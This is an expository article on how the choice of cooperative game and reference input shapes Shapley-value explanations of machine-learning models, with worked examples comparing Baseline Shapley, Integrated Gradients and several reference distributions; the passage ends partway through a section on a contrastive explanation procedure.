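# How the choice of cooperative game changes Shapley-value explanations of models

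## How a model is turned into a cooperative game

Shapley-value explanations are a family of methods that explain a single output of a machine-learning model by assigning each feature of the input a number, called its attribution. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output, often the average output over a dataset. Merrick and Taly (2019) give a typical example in *The Explanation Game*. A model that predicts loan defaults scored one applicant at 0.28, against an average of 0.14 for all applicants, and one of these methods attributed 0.10 of the difference to the number of accounts the applicant had recently opened.

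The Shapley value calculation comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how the members of a group might divide what they earn together. Features take the place of the members, and the model's output takes the place of the earnings. Someone must first build the game from the model. There are several ways to do this, and they can lead to very different attributions for the same model and input.

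### Dividing what a group earns

A cooperative game consists of a finite set N of n players and a function v that assigns a number v(S) to every subset S of N, with v(∅) = 0. Economists call v the characteristic function, while writers on model explanation usually call it the value function, or just the game. A subset S is a coalition, and N itself is the grand coalition. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) give the example of a company where v(S) is the day's profit if exactly the employees in S choose to work. The problem is to decide how much of the profit v(N) each employee should get when they all work.

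The mathematician Lloyd Shapley gave an answer in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*. Player i's marginal contribution to a coalition S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change when i joins. The Shapley value of player i is a weighted sum of these contributions over all coalitions that do not already contain i:

φᵢ(v) = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The weights look arbitrary until one imagines the players walking into a room one at a time, in random order. Player i finds exactly the coalition S inside if the members of S came first, in any of their |S|! orders, and the other n − |S| − 1 players come later, in any of theirs. That accounts for |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of the n! possible orders, which is the weight in the formula. So the same quantity is also a plain average over joining orders:

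φᵢ(v) = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders of [ v(players before i, and i) − v(players before i) ]

Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, give a three-player game in which the players earn 7, 11 and 14 alone. Players 1 and 2 together earn 18, players 1 and 3 earn 21, players 2 and 3 earn 23, and all three earn 25. A player's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across the six orders in which the players can join. Player 1 adds 7 in four of the orders and 2 in the two where it joins last, which averages to 32/6, or about 5.3. Players 2 and 3 get 50/6 and 68/6, and the three shares add up to 25.

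With two players only two orders exist, and the formula shrinks to the mean of two marginal contributions, one for arriving first and one for arriving last:

φ₁(v) = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1,2}) − v({2}) ]

### The axioms and the uniqueness theorem

Why this average and not some other rule? The usual defence is axiomatic. One writes down conditions that a fair division ought to meet and shows that a single rule meets them. The modern list has four:

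- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S containing neither i nor j, then i and j get equal shares.
- Dummy (or null player): if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S, then i gets zero.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's share in it is the same weighted sum of that player's shares in the two.

By theorem, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Shapley needed only three, because his efficiency axiom also covered dummy players. As stated in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, if v(S) = v(S ∩ T) for every S, so that only members of T matter, then the members of T must share exactly v(T). This gives ordinary efficiency when T includes every player, and it leaves a dummy player with nothing when T includes everyone else.

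The proof of uniqueness starts with a game that, for a given non-empty coalition T, assigns 1 to every coalition containing all of T and 0 to every other. Players outside T are dummies, so they get nothing. Members of T are interchangeable, so they split the 1 equally. The axioms therefore determine each player's share in this game and in any multiple of it. Every game on N is a sum of multiples of such games, one for each non-empty T, so linearity determines the shares in every game. The proof does not depend on who the players are or how v was chosen.

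Machine learning mostly uses a different version of the theorem, which the economist Peyton Young proved in 1985. Young kept efficiency and symmetry but replaced the other two axioms with monotonicity, which requires that if a player's marginal contributions in one game are all at least as large as in another, the player's share is at least as large too. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted this result to models, renamed monotonicity "consistency", and argued that symmetry was redundant. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, showed with a counterexample that symmetry is needed. The counterexample is a rule that puts the players in one fixed order and gives each player the marginal contribution made in that order. This rule is efficient and consistent, but it can give interchangeable players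 different shares. If each of two players earns 1 alone and the pair earns 3, the rule gives one player 1 and the other 2, while the Shapley value gives each 1.5. After restoring symmetry and making small corrections to the other conditions, van Batenburg proves the uniqueness result for models in full.

### What the theorem leaves open

So there is one right way to divide v, at least for anyone who accepts the axioms. Where does v come from?

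This question hardly arises in economics, because cooperative game theory takes the coalitions and what each can earn as given, as Serrano (2007) explains in *Cooperative Games*. In his introduction, Shapley assumes that characteristic functions represent games adequately, an assumption he inherited from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. For example, a company makes some profit when half its staff are absent, even if nobody has measured it.

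A cooperative game needs a value for every coalition of players, here the features, but a model f returns a number only for a complete list of feature values. A loan model with five inputs, for example, has no output for income alone. As Lundberg and Lee write, "most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing input values". *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses a small diabetes dataset with ten features as its test case. Ten features form 1,024 coalitions, counting the empty one. The model and the input being explained, x, fix only the value of the full coalition, v(N) = f(x), so whoever builds the game must supply the other 1,023.

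(For a model, v(∅) is usually the reference output and not zero. This is harmless. Subtracting v(∅) from every value restores the textbook definition and leaves all marginal contributions as they were, and efficiency then means that the attributions sum to v(N) − v(∅).)

The standard definition also presupposes, as Serrano points out, that players outside a coalition cannot prevent it from achieving its payoffs. Employees who stay at home do not interfere with the day's work, but absent features do, in a sense, because each still has a slot in the input vector and the value put there can change the output.

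Sundararajan and Najmi attribute the problem to the fact that "there are two functions at work here", the model f and the game v. The four axioms are game-level axioms, which are conditions on how a rule divides v. People who use Shapley explanations mostly want model-level properties, which are conditions on how attributions relate to f. The two are easy to confuse, especially with the dummy axiom. A feature is unused if changing its value alone never changes the model's output; formally, f(x) = f(r) for any two inputs x and r that differ only in that feature. A dummy player is one that never changes v, and the dummy axiom gives it zero. The axiom therefore guarantees zero for an unused feature only if that feature is also a dummy player, which depends on how the values for absent features are chosen.

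Researchers still sometimes confuse properties of the game v with properties of the model f. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists, among the properties that single out the Shapley framework, that a feature which never changes the model's prediction gets zero. Shapley's axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes the value of v when it joins a coalition, and the version stated in terms of f is true for only some games. Chen and colleagues warn against this confusion and add that every variant of the method satisfies all the axioms for its own game. The axioms therefore give no reason to prefer one game over another.

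If two people accept the axioms and agree on v, the uniqueness theorem settles how to divide it. The theorem doesn't justify the choice of v, though people often use it that way. Sundararajan and Najmi's conclusion that the existence of many games makes the uniqueness result "meaningless" is therefore a little strong.

### The choices someone has to make

Four decisions turn a model into a game.

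Turning a model into a game requires choosing the players. Each feature is usually a player, but a player can also be a group of features. For an image classifier with an input of 256 × 256 pixels, Van Batenburg divides the image into four blocks, so that the game has four players instead of 65,536.

Another choice is the game's payoff. For explaining a single prediction, the payoff is the model's output, but Chen and colleagues note that it can also be the model's error on one example or on a whole dataset.

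Most of the disagreement is over how to treat absent features. One can replace them with fixed values, or replace them many times with random draws and average the model's outputs. The draws may or may not depend on the features that are present. One can also avoid replacing values by training a separate model for every subset of features. Merrick and Taly examined several published methods and found that they all average over random draws and differ only in the distribution they draw from.

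The final choice is the reference, which is the input or collection of inputs that supplies the values that fill in for absent features. The reference helps determine v(∅), and therefore the total that the Shapley values must account for. The loan applicant's score of 0.28 is 0.14 above the average for all applicants, but 0.23 above the average for accepted applicants, which is 0.05.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods whose attributions sum to the output, calls the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based attribution and traces much of the field's disagreement to it. The field's history helps explain why so few people noticed they were making this choice.

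### From regression to SHAP

Statisticians were the first to turn a model into a cooperative game. In 2001 Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin used the Shapley value to divide a linear regression's R², the share of variance in the outcome that the regression explains, among correlated predictors. Their v(S) is naturally defined as the R² of the regression refitted with only the predictors in S. This requires a new model for every subset, over a thousand for ten predictors. The result describes all of these models together, so it is a doubtful explanation of any single one.

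Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, turned from overall fit to individual predictions, and used random sampling to avoid going through exponentially many coalitions. It is unclear exactly which game they used. Lundberg and Lee, citing a later paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, describe the method as averaging over samples from the training data. Merrick and Taly read the 2010 paper as assuming that all inputs are equally likely, and found that the later one specifies only that values are chosen "at random". Averaging over the training data and treating all inputs as equally likely give different games unless the data are uniformly distributed.

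In 2016 Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick proposed Quantitative Input Influence, a framework for auditing automated decisions. Its Shapley-based measure draws a value for each absent feature from that feature's marginal distribution, independently of the other features. This breaks every correlation in the data, including those among the absent features.

Lundberg and Lee then tried to bring the field together. In a short forerunner, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), they had argued that several explanation methods were approximations to Shapley values of an expected output. The 2017 paper named the approach SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations, and by October 2025 it had more than 29,000 citations. Its definition of the game comes in a few lines, which deserve slow reading. With X for a random input from the data and x for the explained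 input, the value of a coalition S is the average output over inputs that share the known features:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | the features in S have the values they have in x ]

This game, called the conditional game, is hard to compute because few rows of a dataset, perhaps none, match x on many features at once. Lundberg and Lee therefore simplify it by assuming that the features are independent and drawing the absent ones from the data without regard to the present ones. The result is called the marginal game. If the model is also linear, one can simplify further by setting every absent feature to its mean. This gives a baseline game, which uses one fixed reference input.

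Lundberg and Lee present the last two as approximations to the first, and under the stated assumptions they are. But real features are seldom independent, and when they are dependent, the marginal game is a different game with its own Shapley values. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose algorithm in the same paper, relies in practice on the independence assumption, so the name SHAP came to cover both a definition and a computation that can disagree with it. Lundberg and Lee do include the correct but easily missed qualification that their uniqueness theorem holds "for a given simplified input mapping", meaning a given way of handling absent features. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the axioms never justified the choice of conditional expectations.

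Papers still differ in which game they use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional game as standard and sets the marginal one aside. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026), published eight months later, adopts the marginal game and mentions the conditional one as an alternative.

### Two small models

Merrick and Taly show how much the choice of game can matter with an example small enough to check by hand, adapted from the work on Quantitative Input Influence. A moving company uses a model to decide whom to hire. The model has two yes-or-no inputs, whether the applicant is male and whether the applicant is a good lifter, and it outputs 1 for "hire" and 0 for "no hire". One candidate model outputs 1 for every man, regardless of lifting ability, and the other outputs 1 only for men who are good lifters.

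| Male | Good lifter | Share of applicants | Output, male-only model | Output, model that needs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The input being explained is (1,1), a man who lifts well, and both models output 1 for him. The male-only model outputs 0.9 on average over all applicants, and the stricter model outputs 0.5. The inputs are correlated because every good lifter in this population is a man.

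The male-only model does not use the lifting feature. Merrick and Taly computed its attributions exactly under four published methods, so the differences between them are not due to sampling error. Three methods gave lifting no credit. SHAP, in its conditional definition, gave it half the credit, as much as being male. To someone auditing the model for sex discrimination, the SHAP result would make the model appear to weigh sex and ability equally, although it hires on sex alone.

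The two-player formula shows where the range from none to half comes from. Write M for male and L for lifting. Once M is present the output is 1 whatever goes into the lifting slot, so v({M}) = v({M,L}) = 1 and lifting adds nothing by arriving last. What remains is its contribution on arriving first:

φ(L) = ½ [ v({L}) − v(∅) ]

Lifting gets zero if v({L}) equals v(∅), and half of the total to be shared if v({L}) equals 1. The model alone cannot determine v({L}), because it has no output for an applicant who lifts well but whose sex is unspecified.

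The same structure appears with continuous features in an even simpler model, f(x₁, x₂) = x₂. Let both features have a standard normal distribution with correlation 0.8, and let the explained input be (1,1). The output is 1 and the average output is 0, so the attributions divide a difference of 1. The model doesn't use x₁, but the value of x₁ helps predict x₂. As before, v({2}) = v({1,2}) = 1, and the attribution of x₁ is half of v({1}). Any disagreement about this model's attributions is therefore about v({1}), the value of the coalition in which x₁ = 1 is present and x₂, the only feature the model uses, is absent.

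## Comparing with one reference input

The simplest way to give every coalition a value is to choose one complete reference input r and take the values of absent features from it:

v(S) = f(x on the features in S, r on all the others)

This rule defines the baseline game. In the example f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ with reference (0,0), v({1}) is the model's output at (1,0), which is 0, so x₁ gets nothing and x₂ gets the full 1. The correlation between the features makes no difference because the calculation doesn't use probabilities. Sundararajan and Najmi call the resulting attributions Baseline Shapley.

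The stricter hiring model, which outputs 1 only for men who lift well, takes a little more work. The explained input is again (1,1), and the reference (0,0) is a woman who does not lift well. The model's outputs give v(∅) = f(0,0) = 0, v({M}) = f(1,0) = 0, v({L}) = f(0,1) = 0 and v({M,L}) = f(1,1) = 1. Then

φ(M) = ½ [0 − 0] + ½ [1 − 0] = ½

and the same sum gives ½ for lifting. Neither feature achieves anything alone, so they split the credit. For the model that hires every man, the same reference gives 1 to being male and 0 to lifting.

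### Properties of the model

In the baseline game each v(S) is a single output of f, so here, unlike in some other games, the Shapley axioms do guarantee something about the model. Sundararajan and Najmi state that Baseline Shapley is the only attribution method with the following five properties (given some technical conditions), all of them model-level:

- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. The attributions for a forest of decision trees, for example, are the average of those for the trees.
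- Dummy: an unused feature gets zero.
- Affine scale invariance: the units and zero point of a feature don't matter. A temperature gets the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit, provided that one converts the model and the reference too.
- Demand monotonicity: if the model's output never falls when feature i rises, then raising i in the explained input, with everything else fixed, never lowers i's attribution.
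- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the explained input and equal values in the reference, they get equal attributions.

Baseline Shapley has these properties. Switching an unused feature from its reference value to its explained value never changes the output, so the feature is a dummy player in the game and gets zero. Feature i's marginal contribution is the output with xᵢ in its slot minus the output with rᵢ there. Demand monotonicity holds because raising xᵢ cannot lower the first term and does not affect the second.

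The list omits efficiency, the condition that attributions sum to f(x) − f(r). The theorem needs it, because doubling every Baseline Shapley attribution would preserve all five listed properties. Sundararajan and Najmi include efficiency in the result they build on and describe it as part of the framing of the problem, so the omission looks like an oversight.

### A proof borrowed from cost-sharing

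It is harder to show that no other method has these properties, and Sundararajan and Najmi use a result from economics to do it. In a cost-sharing problem, several people each demand some amount of a good, and f gives the cost of meeting all the demands. The reference is zero demand, demands are never negative, and extra demand never lowers the cost. Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, studied rules that are additive in the cost function and charge nothing to people whose demand has no effect on cost. They proved that the only such rules satisfying both scale invariance and demand monotonicity are those that average marginal costs over orders of arrival, with some probability for each order. If the rule must also be symmetric, only the plain average over all orders remains. Economists call this the Shapley–Shubik method, and it is the same as Baseline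 Shapley with the reference at zero.

Unlike a cost function, a model can have a nonzero reference input, and its output can fall when a feature rises. The proof removes these differences in two steps.

We first shift each feature so that its reference value becomes 0, and flip its sign if the explained value is then negative. This changes no attribution, by affine scale invariance. We then choose a linear function g steep enough that f + g never decreases in any feature, which is possible if f has bounded derivatives. Since f = (f + g) − g is a difference of two cost functions, linearity implies that the attributions for f are the differences between two sets of cost shares. Friedman and Moulin's theorem determines both sets, and therefore the attributions.

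In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out a gap in this argument. Cost shares are non-negative by definition, but a linear and scale-invariant attribution method can still give negative amounts when f is a cost function. Their counterexample has one feature and assigns it f(r) − f(x), the correct amount with the wrong sign. This rule is linear and scale invariant, yet its attributions are not differences of cost shares. An extra condition, non-decreasing positivity, closes this gap. It requires that no feature gets a negative attribution if moving features from the reference towards the explained input never lowers the output. The reduction to cost-sharing holds under this added condition, which Baseline Shapley satisfies.

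The reversed-sign rule exposes a flaw in the proof, but it violates efficiency and demand monotonicity, so it is not a second method that meets all the conditions.

### Integrated Gradients

Baseline Shapley moves each feature from its reference value to its explained value in one jump. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, moves all the features together along the straight line from r to x. Each feature gets the part of the change in output that comes from its own movement:

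IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (r + t(x − r)) dt

These attributions also sum to f(x) − f(r). The formula comes from the Aumann–Shapley value, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed in the 1970s to extend the Shapley value to continuous settings. If we split each feature's move from r to x into m equal steps and treat each step as a separate player, then taking the steps in random order gives a path that gets closer to the straight line as m grows. For a smooth f, the total Shapley value of each feature's steps approaches that feature's Integrated Gradients attribution.

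The method needs gradients, so it does not apply to decision trees. For neural networks, it takes far less computation than Baseline Shapley. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan found that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are usually enough, whereas Baseline Shapley is defined over all coalitions of features, and an image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 features and therefore 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ coalitions.

Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients can disagree even on very simple functions. For f = (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5,1), with reference (0,0), the outputs are f(5,1) = 216, f(5,0) = 125, f(0,1) = 1 and f(0,0) = 0. Baseline Shapley therefore attributes ½ × 125 + ½ × (216 − 1) = 170 to x₁ and the remaining 46 to x₂. Integrated Gradients attributes 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂. The results differ because Baseline Shapley splits the cross terms of the expanded cube, 3x₁²x₂ and 3x₁x₂², equally between the variables, while Integrated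 Gradients splits them in proportion to the variables' exponents.

| Term | Value at (5,1) | Baseline Shapley, x₁ and x₂ | Integrated Gradients, x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁³ | 125 | 125 and 0 | 125 and 0 |
| 3x₁²x₂ | 75 | 37.5 and 37.5 | 50 and 25 |
| 3x₁x₂² | 15 | 7.5 and 7.5 | 5 and 10 |
| x₂³ | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Total | 216 | 170 and 46 | 180 and 36 |

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) explain in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that Baseline Shapley splits each product of features equally among those features, while Integrated Gradients splits it in proportion to their exponents. They consider the equal split naive for a term like x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, where Integrated Gradients attributes 100/101 of the term to x₁.

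The 5:1 ratio of 180 to 36 is an example of proportionality, which means that attributions are proportional to the feature values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that Integrated Gradients is the only method that combines proportionality with linearity, affine scale invariance, efficiency and non-decreasing positivity. So each of the two methods has its own uniqueness theorem.

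For f = min(x₁, x₂) at the same two points, the outputs are f(5,1) = 1 and f(5,0) = f(0,1) = 0. Baseline Shapley gives each feature 0.5, because both are needed to raise the output. (A preprint of Sundararajan and Najmi's paper gives different figures for this case, which do not follow from its own definition.) Integrated Gradients gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because x₂ is the smaller feature along the whole straight line, so only changes in x₂ affect the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan discuss a similar example and call the preference between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

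The minimum also shows that Integrated Gradients violates demand monotonicity, which requires that if a function never decreases in an input, raising that input never lowers its attribution. When x₂ is 1 and x₁ rises from 0.9 to 1.1, the Integrated Gradients attribution of x₁ falls from 0.9 to 0, because x₁ is no longer the smaller value. The Baseline Shapley attribution of x₁ rises from 0.45 to 0.5. Friedman and Moulin show that no rule in the class they study satisfies both demand monotonicity and proportionality.

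For tabular data, Baseline Shapley seems fairly clearly the better choice, because demand monotonicity makes sense for any numerical feature. Proportionality is reasonable when the features are amounts of the same thing, such as dollars from several investors, but tabular features often measure different things, such as age and income. For images, Baseline Shapley usually takes too much computation.

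### What the reference determines

Both methods give zero attribution to a feature whose value is the same in the reference and the explained input. This is because switching such a feature in the baseline game does not change the model's input, and the factor xᵢ − rᵢ in Integrated Gradients is zero.

Comparing with one reference input can be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a rejected loan applicant, who can get another qualification but can't change their age. If the reference has the applicant's age, age gets zero attribution, and the explanation divides the whole difference in the model's output among features the applicant can change.

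Using a single reference input can also hide what an auditor is looking for. If we explain the hiring of the man who lifts well by comparing him with (1,0), a man who doesn't, the explanation for the stricter hiring model gives all the credit to lifting and none to sex. The model that hires every man outputs 1 for both men, so there is no difference to explain. Both results are correct comparisons between two men, but neither shows whether the model discriminates against women. The loan explanation has the same problem, since a lender whose model penalises age could satisfy every applicant's request for an explanation without mentioning age.

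Sometimes zero attributions are wrong for the purpose of explaining a model's output. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that with an all-black reference image, every black pixel gets zero attribution, even when the model is recognising a blackbird.

In other cases the question determines the reference. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) is about a forecast that changes between two runs of a model. The first run's input is the obvious reference, and inputs that stayed the same should get zero attribution. Using a collection of plausible earlier runs instead would explain the difference from an expected forecast, not the change between the two runs.

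### Is there a neutral reference?

Many questions don't specify a comparison, such as why a network labelled a photograph "fireboat". In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues thought that most deep networks have a natural neutral input, such as a black image for object recognition or an all-zero embedding vector for text. They advised checking that the model's score for this input is close to zero. They added that the input should also contain no signal, because an input with signal, such as a slightly altered picture of a microscope, can also score zero for "elephant". Sundararajan and Najmi later accepted that sometimes "there is no compelling choice of one baseline over another".

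*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of brain scans, climate data and photographs in which different supposedly neutral references led to different attributions. In one of them, Pascal Sturmfels and colleagues compared constant, noisy, blurred and maximally distant images and found no best choice. Part of the problem is that any value used to represent "absent" is also a value the feature could really have, as black is for a pixel.

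Morasso and colleagues propose defining a neutral reference by the model's output. For a two-class classifier, their reference is the nearest realistic input to which the model gives a probability of 0.5. Their algorithm finds candidates by stepping from the explained input towards examples of the opposite class, taking smaller steps as the prediction approaches 0.5. They tested it on synthetic data, including simulated brain images with 5,290 features, 53 of them informative. All the Integrated Gradients attributions were positive with the proposed reference, while an arbitrary reference gave both positive and negative ones.

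They count this as an advantage, but it is weak evidence that the explanation is better. The line from the nearest boundary point to the explained input follows the direction in which the output rises fastest, so positive attributions are close to automatic. Positive attributions can also mislead. For example, a model might approve an applicant with a high income and large debts. If the nearest borderline applicant has a slightly lower income and slightly larger debts, the approved applicant's debts get positive credit because they are smaller than the borderline applicant's. This credit reasonably reflects what keeps the applicant above the approval threshold, but it is a poor guide to whether debt counts against them.

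*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026), a variant of Integrated Gradients for image classifiers, replaces the reference input with a reference prediction that assigns equal probability to every class. The algorithm alters the explained image step by step to move the model's prediction towards this reference, and integrates gradients along the path. On six networks, the method clearly improved one score of explanation quality and stayed competitive on others. But the final altered image still functions as a reference input, because the attributions sum to the difference between the model's outputs for that image and the original. The user no longer chooses this image and may find it hard to interpret.

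Switching to another kind of attribution method doesn't avoid the problem either. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that methods that don't let the user set a reference, such as multiplying each input by its gradient, fix one implicitly.

The remaining option is to choose the reference case by case, as *OperatorSHAP* (2026) recommends for networks that model physical systems. A permeability or density of zero may be physically inadmissible, so the mean is a better reference there. In the paper's tests on two physical systems, the choice between zero and the mean hardly affected the reported faithfulness of the explanations. However, the tests judged each explanation against its own reference, and two explanations can both score well while giving different attributions. Where no single reference is defensible, one can average over many.

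### Mixed inputs

Baseline Shapley also runs the model on inputs that combine parts of x with parts of r, and these may be unlike anything in the data. In the hiring example, v({L}) is the output at (0,1), a woman who lifts well, but the population contains no such applicant.

A third model, which hires every good lifter, agrees with the stricter model on every actual applicant. But with (0,0) as the reference input, Baseline Shapley gives lifting the full credit of 1 under the third model and only ½ under the stricter one, entirely because their outputs differ at (0,1). If a woman who lifts well might one day apply, this difference between the models is important. However, if a model learned from this population alone, nothing in the data constrained its output at (0,1), so half of the credit could depend on how training happened to set that output.

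Sundararajan, Taly and Yan raised this worry as a speculation in 2017, when they compared Integrated Gradients with the Shapley–Shubik method. With a black reference, Integrated Gradients uses dimmer copies of the photograph, while Baseline Shapley uses copies with parts blacked out. Integrated Gradients loses this advantage for yes-or-no features, because the straight line from (0,0) to (1,1) includes impossible inputs, such as an applicant who is half male.

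A reference close to the explained input reduces the problem. If the two differ in only k features, the baseline game uses at most 2ᵏ distinct inputs, however many features the model has, and each matches the explained input on every other feature.

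## Comparing with a distribution of reference inputs

To average over many references, we choose a probability distribution D over complete inputs, draw a reference input R from it, and give each coalition its average value across the resulting baseline games:

v(S) = E[ f(x on the features in S, R on all the others) ], with R drawn from D

The value of the empty coalition is now the model's average output over the reference distribution D, so the attributions add up to f(x) minus that average.

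The attributions in this game are averages of Baseline Shapley attributions. If v_r is the baseline game with reference r, the proof takes two lines:

v(S) = E[ v_R(S) ] for every coalition S, by definition

φᵢ(v) = E[ φᵢ(v_R) ] for every feature i, by linearity

The second line follows from the first because v is a sum of baseline games weighted by the probabilities in D. So we can explain the prediction against each reference separately and then average the results.

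An unused feature therefore gets zero for any D, because its attribution is the average of its attributions against single references, which are all zero. In the example f(x₁, x₂) = x₂, with references drawn from the data, v({1}) and v(∅) both equal the average of x₂ over the data, which is 0, so x₁ gets zero. In the conditional game, an unused feature can get a nonzero attribution. That game doesn't fit this definition, because the distribution it draws from changes with the coalition.

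Averaging does not remove mixed inputs. The game still runs the model on parts of x combined with parts of each reference.

### Four reference distributions

The published methods and their variants mostly use one of four distributions:

- The data distribution. Each reference is a row of the dataset, and all rows are equally likely. This gives the marginal game, which Kernel SHAP computes. All the absent features take their values from the same row, so their correlations with one another survive, but their correlations with the present features do not.
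- The product of the single-feature distributions. Each absent feature takes its value from a separately drawn row, as in the framework from Datta, Sen and Zick's *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*.
- The uniform distribution. Every possible value of a feature is equally likely, however rare it is in the data. Merrick and Taly tentatively associate this choice with IME, the method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko.
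- The distribution of a chosen subgroup, such as all the applicants whom a lender accepted.

The marginal game is now the most common. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) note in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* that it has displaced the conditional game in recent work and that the most widely used software packages compute it. They define SHAP as an average over reference inputs.

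The hiring example shows how the distributions differ. The explained input is again (1,1), a man who lifts well, and only four references are possible. For each reference, the table gives the Baseline Shapley attributions (credit for being male, then credit for lifting) and the reference's probability under three of the distributions.

| Reference (male, good lifter) | Male-only model | Model that needs both | Data | Product | Uniform |
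|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1 and 0 | ½ and ½ | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| (0,1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| (1,0) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| (1,1) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Multiplying and adding gives the attributions in each game. For example, under the data distribution and the stricter model, lifting's attribution is 0.1 × ½ + 0.4 × 1 = 0.45. The last two rows of the table below use subgroups as references.

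| Reference distribution | Male-only model | Model that needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Data (Kernel SHAP) | 0.10 and 0 | 0.05 and 0.45 |
| Product (Quantitative Input Influence) | 0.10 and 0 | 0.075 and 0.475 |
| Uniform (IME) | 0.50 and 0 | 0.375 and 0.375 |
| Female applicants only | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Male applicants only | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0.44 |

Lifting gets no credit under the male-only model in any row, as it must. The other credits vary a lot from row to row. The credit for being male under that model ranges from 0 to 1 and always equals the share of women among the references.

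### Why a rare value earns more

The stricter model uses its two inputs in the same way, and the man has the value 1 for both. Yet the marginal game gives lifting nine times as much credit as being male, because a feature gets no credit against a reference applicant who has the same value for it. Being male therefore gets credit only against the 10% of applicants who are women, while lifting gets credit against the 50% who don't lift well.

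Merrick and Taly regard this as a defect, since the two features get different attributions even though they affect the model in the same way. Sundararajan and Najmi make the same objection with a simpler model, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂. The features are independent, and each is either 1 or 2. The probability of a 2 is p for x₁ and q for x₂. For the input (2,2), each feature's attribution is its value minus its mean, which is 1 − p for x₁ and 1 − q for x₂. These attributions differ unless p = q, although the model is symmetric in the two features.

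Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) reply in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that this is the right result. The attributions explain why the output differs from its average, and a value contributes more to that difference the farther it is from its own mean, and nothing if it equals the mean. They add that the symmetry axiom still holds for the game. In this example v({1}) = 2 + E[X₂] and v({2}) = 2 + E[X₁], so the two players are not interchangeable and the axiom doesn't require equal shares.

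This reply is convincing as long as the question is why the output differs from the average. Model-level symmetry requires a reference distribution that treats the two features alike, as the uniform distribution does in the hiring example. The data distribution usually doesn't treat them alike, and it shouldn't if we want to know what is unusual about this applicant.

Suppose only 1% of applicants were women. The marginal game would then give being male a credit of 0.01 under the male-only model, even though the model would still reject every woman. That credit correctly accounts for the difference between this man's score of 1 and the average of 0.99, but it badly understates the discrimination, which is usually what an auditor wants to measure. The auditor should use female applicants as the references, which gives being male the full credit of 1.

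### Formulate, approximate, explain

Merrick and Taly conclude that the person who wants an explanation should choose the reference distribution deliberately instead of leaving it to the software. They base this on work in psychology and philosophy, including Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's 1986 norm theory, which holds that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. What counts as normal depends on the context and on who is asking. If grading software gives an essay a B+, the student probably wants to know what separates it from essays that got an A−, the next grade up. A comparison with every essay in the pool would include many that got lower grades.

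Their procedure has three steps, which they call formulate, approximate, explain:

1. Formulate a contrastive question, such as "why did this essay get a B+ and not an A−?" The question determines the reference distribution, in this case the essays that got an A−.
2. Approximate the attributions by drawing a sample of references and computing Shapley values against each one separately.
3. Explain the prediction by summarising these separate attributions. The mean is one summary, and existing methods report only that. One can also show a few representative comparisons, or sort the comparisons into groups.

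They tested the procedure on three models, each a set of gradient-boosted decision trees with five input features. The first predicts hourly bicycle rentals, the second predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year, and the third predicts whether a borrower will default. They explained a single prediction from each model.

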